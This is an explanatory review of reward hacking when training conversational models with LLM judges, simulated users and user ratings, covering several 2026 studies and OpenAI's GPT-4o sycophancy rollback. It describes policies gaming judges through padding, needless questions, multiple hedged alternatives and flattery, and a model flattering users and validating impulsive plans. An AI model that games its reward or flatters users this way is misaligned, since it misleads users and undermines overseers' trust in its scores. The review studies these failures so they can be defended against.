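A judge has no preference data to overfit, but a policy can exploit whatever the judge's prompt leaves out. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A copy of the model without this training judged each prediction against the person's real reply, giving up to 1 point for how similar the meaning was and up to 1 point for how complete the information was.

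The reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying. But the mean log-probability that the model gave to people's real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 with reasoning. Human annotators chose the model's reply over the real one 36.5% of the time before training and 0% of the time after training on the judge's scores.

The policy learned easily recognisable exploits, such as writing very long replies, confirming details that nobody had questioned, asking needless clarifying questions, copying recent turns and putting several alternative replies in parentheses. One published reply consisted largely of polite reassurance. The scoring encouraged these tricks because completeness falls when a reply leaves something out but not when it adds something, and three alternatives are more likely than one to match the real reply. Filters and a reward for suitable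 length stopped the simplest tricks, but the policy found others.

The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. A stronger judge may be better at telling padding from content. Or the policy may have learned to exploit only the small judge's weaknesses, because Opus was too expensive to train against. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and a policy trained against Opus for a thousand steps might have found other ways to exploit it. Opus's agreement with people was also limited, with correlations above 0.5 for the two criteria used in training but only about 0.35 for style and intention.

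A policy can learn to exploit a flaw in its reward only if it sometimes triggers that flaw by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows this for maths problems, using a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One policy began to exploit the flaw after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. Another gave only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. By this reasoning, policies are especially likely to exploit flaws that reward conversational habits, because any language model occasionally says "Okay" or asks one question too many, and a long conversation gives it many chances to do so.

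### From simulated users to real people

Even if the scores were right, the policy would have learned from a simulated user's reactions, and in most experiments that user is a language model prompted to play a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how training with such a simulator affects the finished assistant. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter model, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a role-playing language model, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had written to chatbots. Two judges scored each complete conversation, and 283 people then compared the resulting assistants while working on a piece of writing.

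| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Preferred to untrained by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator but made no detectable difference to people. The gain shrank to 12 points with an unfamiliar simulator, which was a partial warning but still suggested a large improvement where people found none. These tests used the same judges as training, so the assistant may also have learned to give responses that those judges score highly.

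These were all outcome rewards, so the problem isn't specific to turn-level scores. But it did get worse as conversations went on. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap between an assistant trained with that simulator and one trained with a role-playing simulator widened at later turns.

#### An easy mode

Language models that play the user are less demanding than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored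 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent's work were higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user. A policy trained with these simulated users gets little practice at recovering from its mistakes. It also gets fewer useful comparisons between rollouts. If attempts were independent, all eight rollouts in a GRPO group would succeed about 23% of the time at an 83% success rate, but only 3% of the time at the 63.6% rate with real users.

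MIMESIS is a user simulator of up to 9 billion parameters that learns from human conversations and from users' own notes on what they were thinking. Further training teaches it 13 awkward habits, such as withholding criteria, changing requirements and not answering clarifying questions. Phan and colleagues trained agents with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested them with nine other simulators. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5. Also turning the simulator's private thoughts into coaching notes raised the average to 31.1. The gains transferred well between simulators, but no real person used the trained agents. The benefit may not carry over to people, who couldn't detect a 12-point gain in Suh and colleagues' work.

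It isn't clear how to recognise a good simulator without training a model on it. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on people's chat messages, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the prompted models. Suh and colleagues built their successful simulator the same way. The tasks differ, since customer service involves fixed goals and strict facts, but a simulator can evidently score poorly on resemblance to people in one setting and still be better for training in another.

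#### Rewarding a simulator for passing as human

Simulators trained by reinforcement learning can exploit their own rewards. In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, showed a judge a person's real message and a generated one. The judge gave a score $s$ from 1, when the real message seemed more likely to be the person's, to 7, when the generated one did. The simulator's reward was

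$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

Because of the cap at 5, a policy earns no extra reward for seeming much more human than the human. Wang and colleagues added the cap because early runs had produced this kind of reward hacking.

When 360 people took the same test, they picked the generated message 57% of the time in chat and 50% in Reddit discussions, compared with 49% and 41% for a simulator that had only learned to copy real messages. So a judge's reward can produce improvements that people confirm, unlike in Gandhi and colleagues' result on a similar task. Wang and colleagues used a far larger judge, a length penalty and a policy already trained on human messages, and any of these could explain the difference.

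The 57% is impressive but slightly worrying, because a perfect imitation would score 50%. The simulator may have learned what people expect a chat user to sound like. Wang and colleagues didn't train any assistant with their simulator, so its effect on real conversations is unknown.

### What happened in ChatGPT

Policies can still exploit a reward that comes from real users if it measures the wrong thing about them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

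A thumbs-up on a reply is a turn-level reward from a real person. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how interactions develop over time. Someone may sincerely like being told that their impulsive plan is brilliant, then regret the plan a week later. How much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain, because the GPT‑4o update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

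In 2026, OpenAI explained why ChatGPT's mentions of goblins had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* recounts. A reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing the signal and filtering the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality. Like "Okay" in counselling, a goblin does little harm in one reply, but the habit spread beyond the replies that the signal was meant to score and continued after the signal was removed.

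### How well the defences hold up

*Multiplying turn rewards by the outcome* stops a policy from collecting reward for pleasant turns in failed conversations, but does much less to prevent tricks in successful ones. If 80% of conversations succeed, multiplying by a pass-or-fail outcome removes only a fifth of the reward for saying "Okay". The outcome score must also be right. Zhou and colleagues found that τ-bench's check of the final database was largely unrelated to how people rated the conversation. When a judge supplies the outcome, it may have the same faults as the turn scores. Yu and colleagues' method multiplies by such an outcome, and when they added more dimensions, the gains were far larger with GPT-4o than with human raters. Nobody appears to have compared versions with and without multiplication in an experiment designed to measure hacking.

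Using several criteria helps only if a trick that raises the score on one lowers the score on another. Gandhi and colleagues' two criteria both rewarded padding, so adding them together did not prevent it. Combining criteria with gates works better than adding them, as the medical replies showed, but a judge still has to apply the gate. In the GPT-4o update, adding a signal made the problem worse because it weakened the influence of the one that worked.

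Averaging the scores of two judges should halve the effect of a flaw in one of them, but it doesn't reduce a bias they share. Suh and colleagues used two judges throughout, so their experiment doesn't show how much this helped compared with using one. There is a stronger case for keeping some judges out of training. Suh and colleagues did this for one benchmark, where a separate panel of three gave the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator a modest 55.4% win rate over the untrained one. Such judges need testing on more than a handful of examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 software projects agreed with people on 80% of labels for those projects, but on 51.9% across the full set of 54. In the same paper, an automatic prompt optimiser raised its scores by filling every explanation with the judge's favoured keywords.

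*Varied conversation partners* have better support. On the same benchmark, giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and then a range of personalities raised the win rate over the untrained assistant from 55.4% to 61.3%. With the simulator fine-tuned on human messages, the win rate reached 68.4% without assigned personalities. Using a larger language model in the role-playing simulator did not significantly raise the win rate, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator raised it to 75.0%. Data from real users therefore seems to matter more than variety written into a prompt.

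*Penalties* have the most direct evidence. Baldo and colleagues compared training with and without them and found a clear benefit in single-turn training, in multi-turn training and after retraining the reward model. However, penalties respond to exploits rather than prevent them, and they add a judge that the policy might eventually learn to fool.

*Human evaluation* is the only defence here that can reveal errors shared by the reward model, the judges and the simulator, but it has to measure the right thing. Before the GPT-4o release, a small group of users tried the update and liked it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later said it would block releases over such concerns even when user tests look good. Suh and colleagues' participants also chose the better reply turn by turn, which measures immediate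 appeal more than lasting benefit.

Users' reactions can be useful without being used as a reward. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes searching for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, which judges then examine. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's published rules for model behaviour. OpenAI doesn't train its models to improve this measure, so training doesn't directly reward them for keeping users cheerful while breaking the rules.
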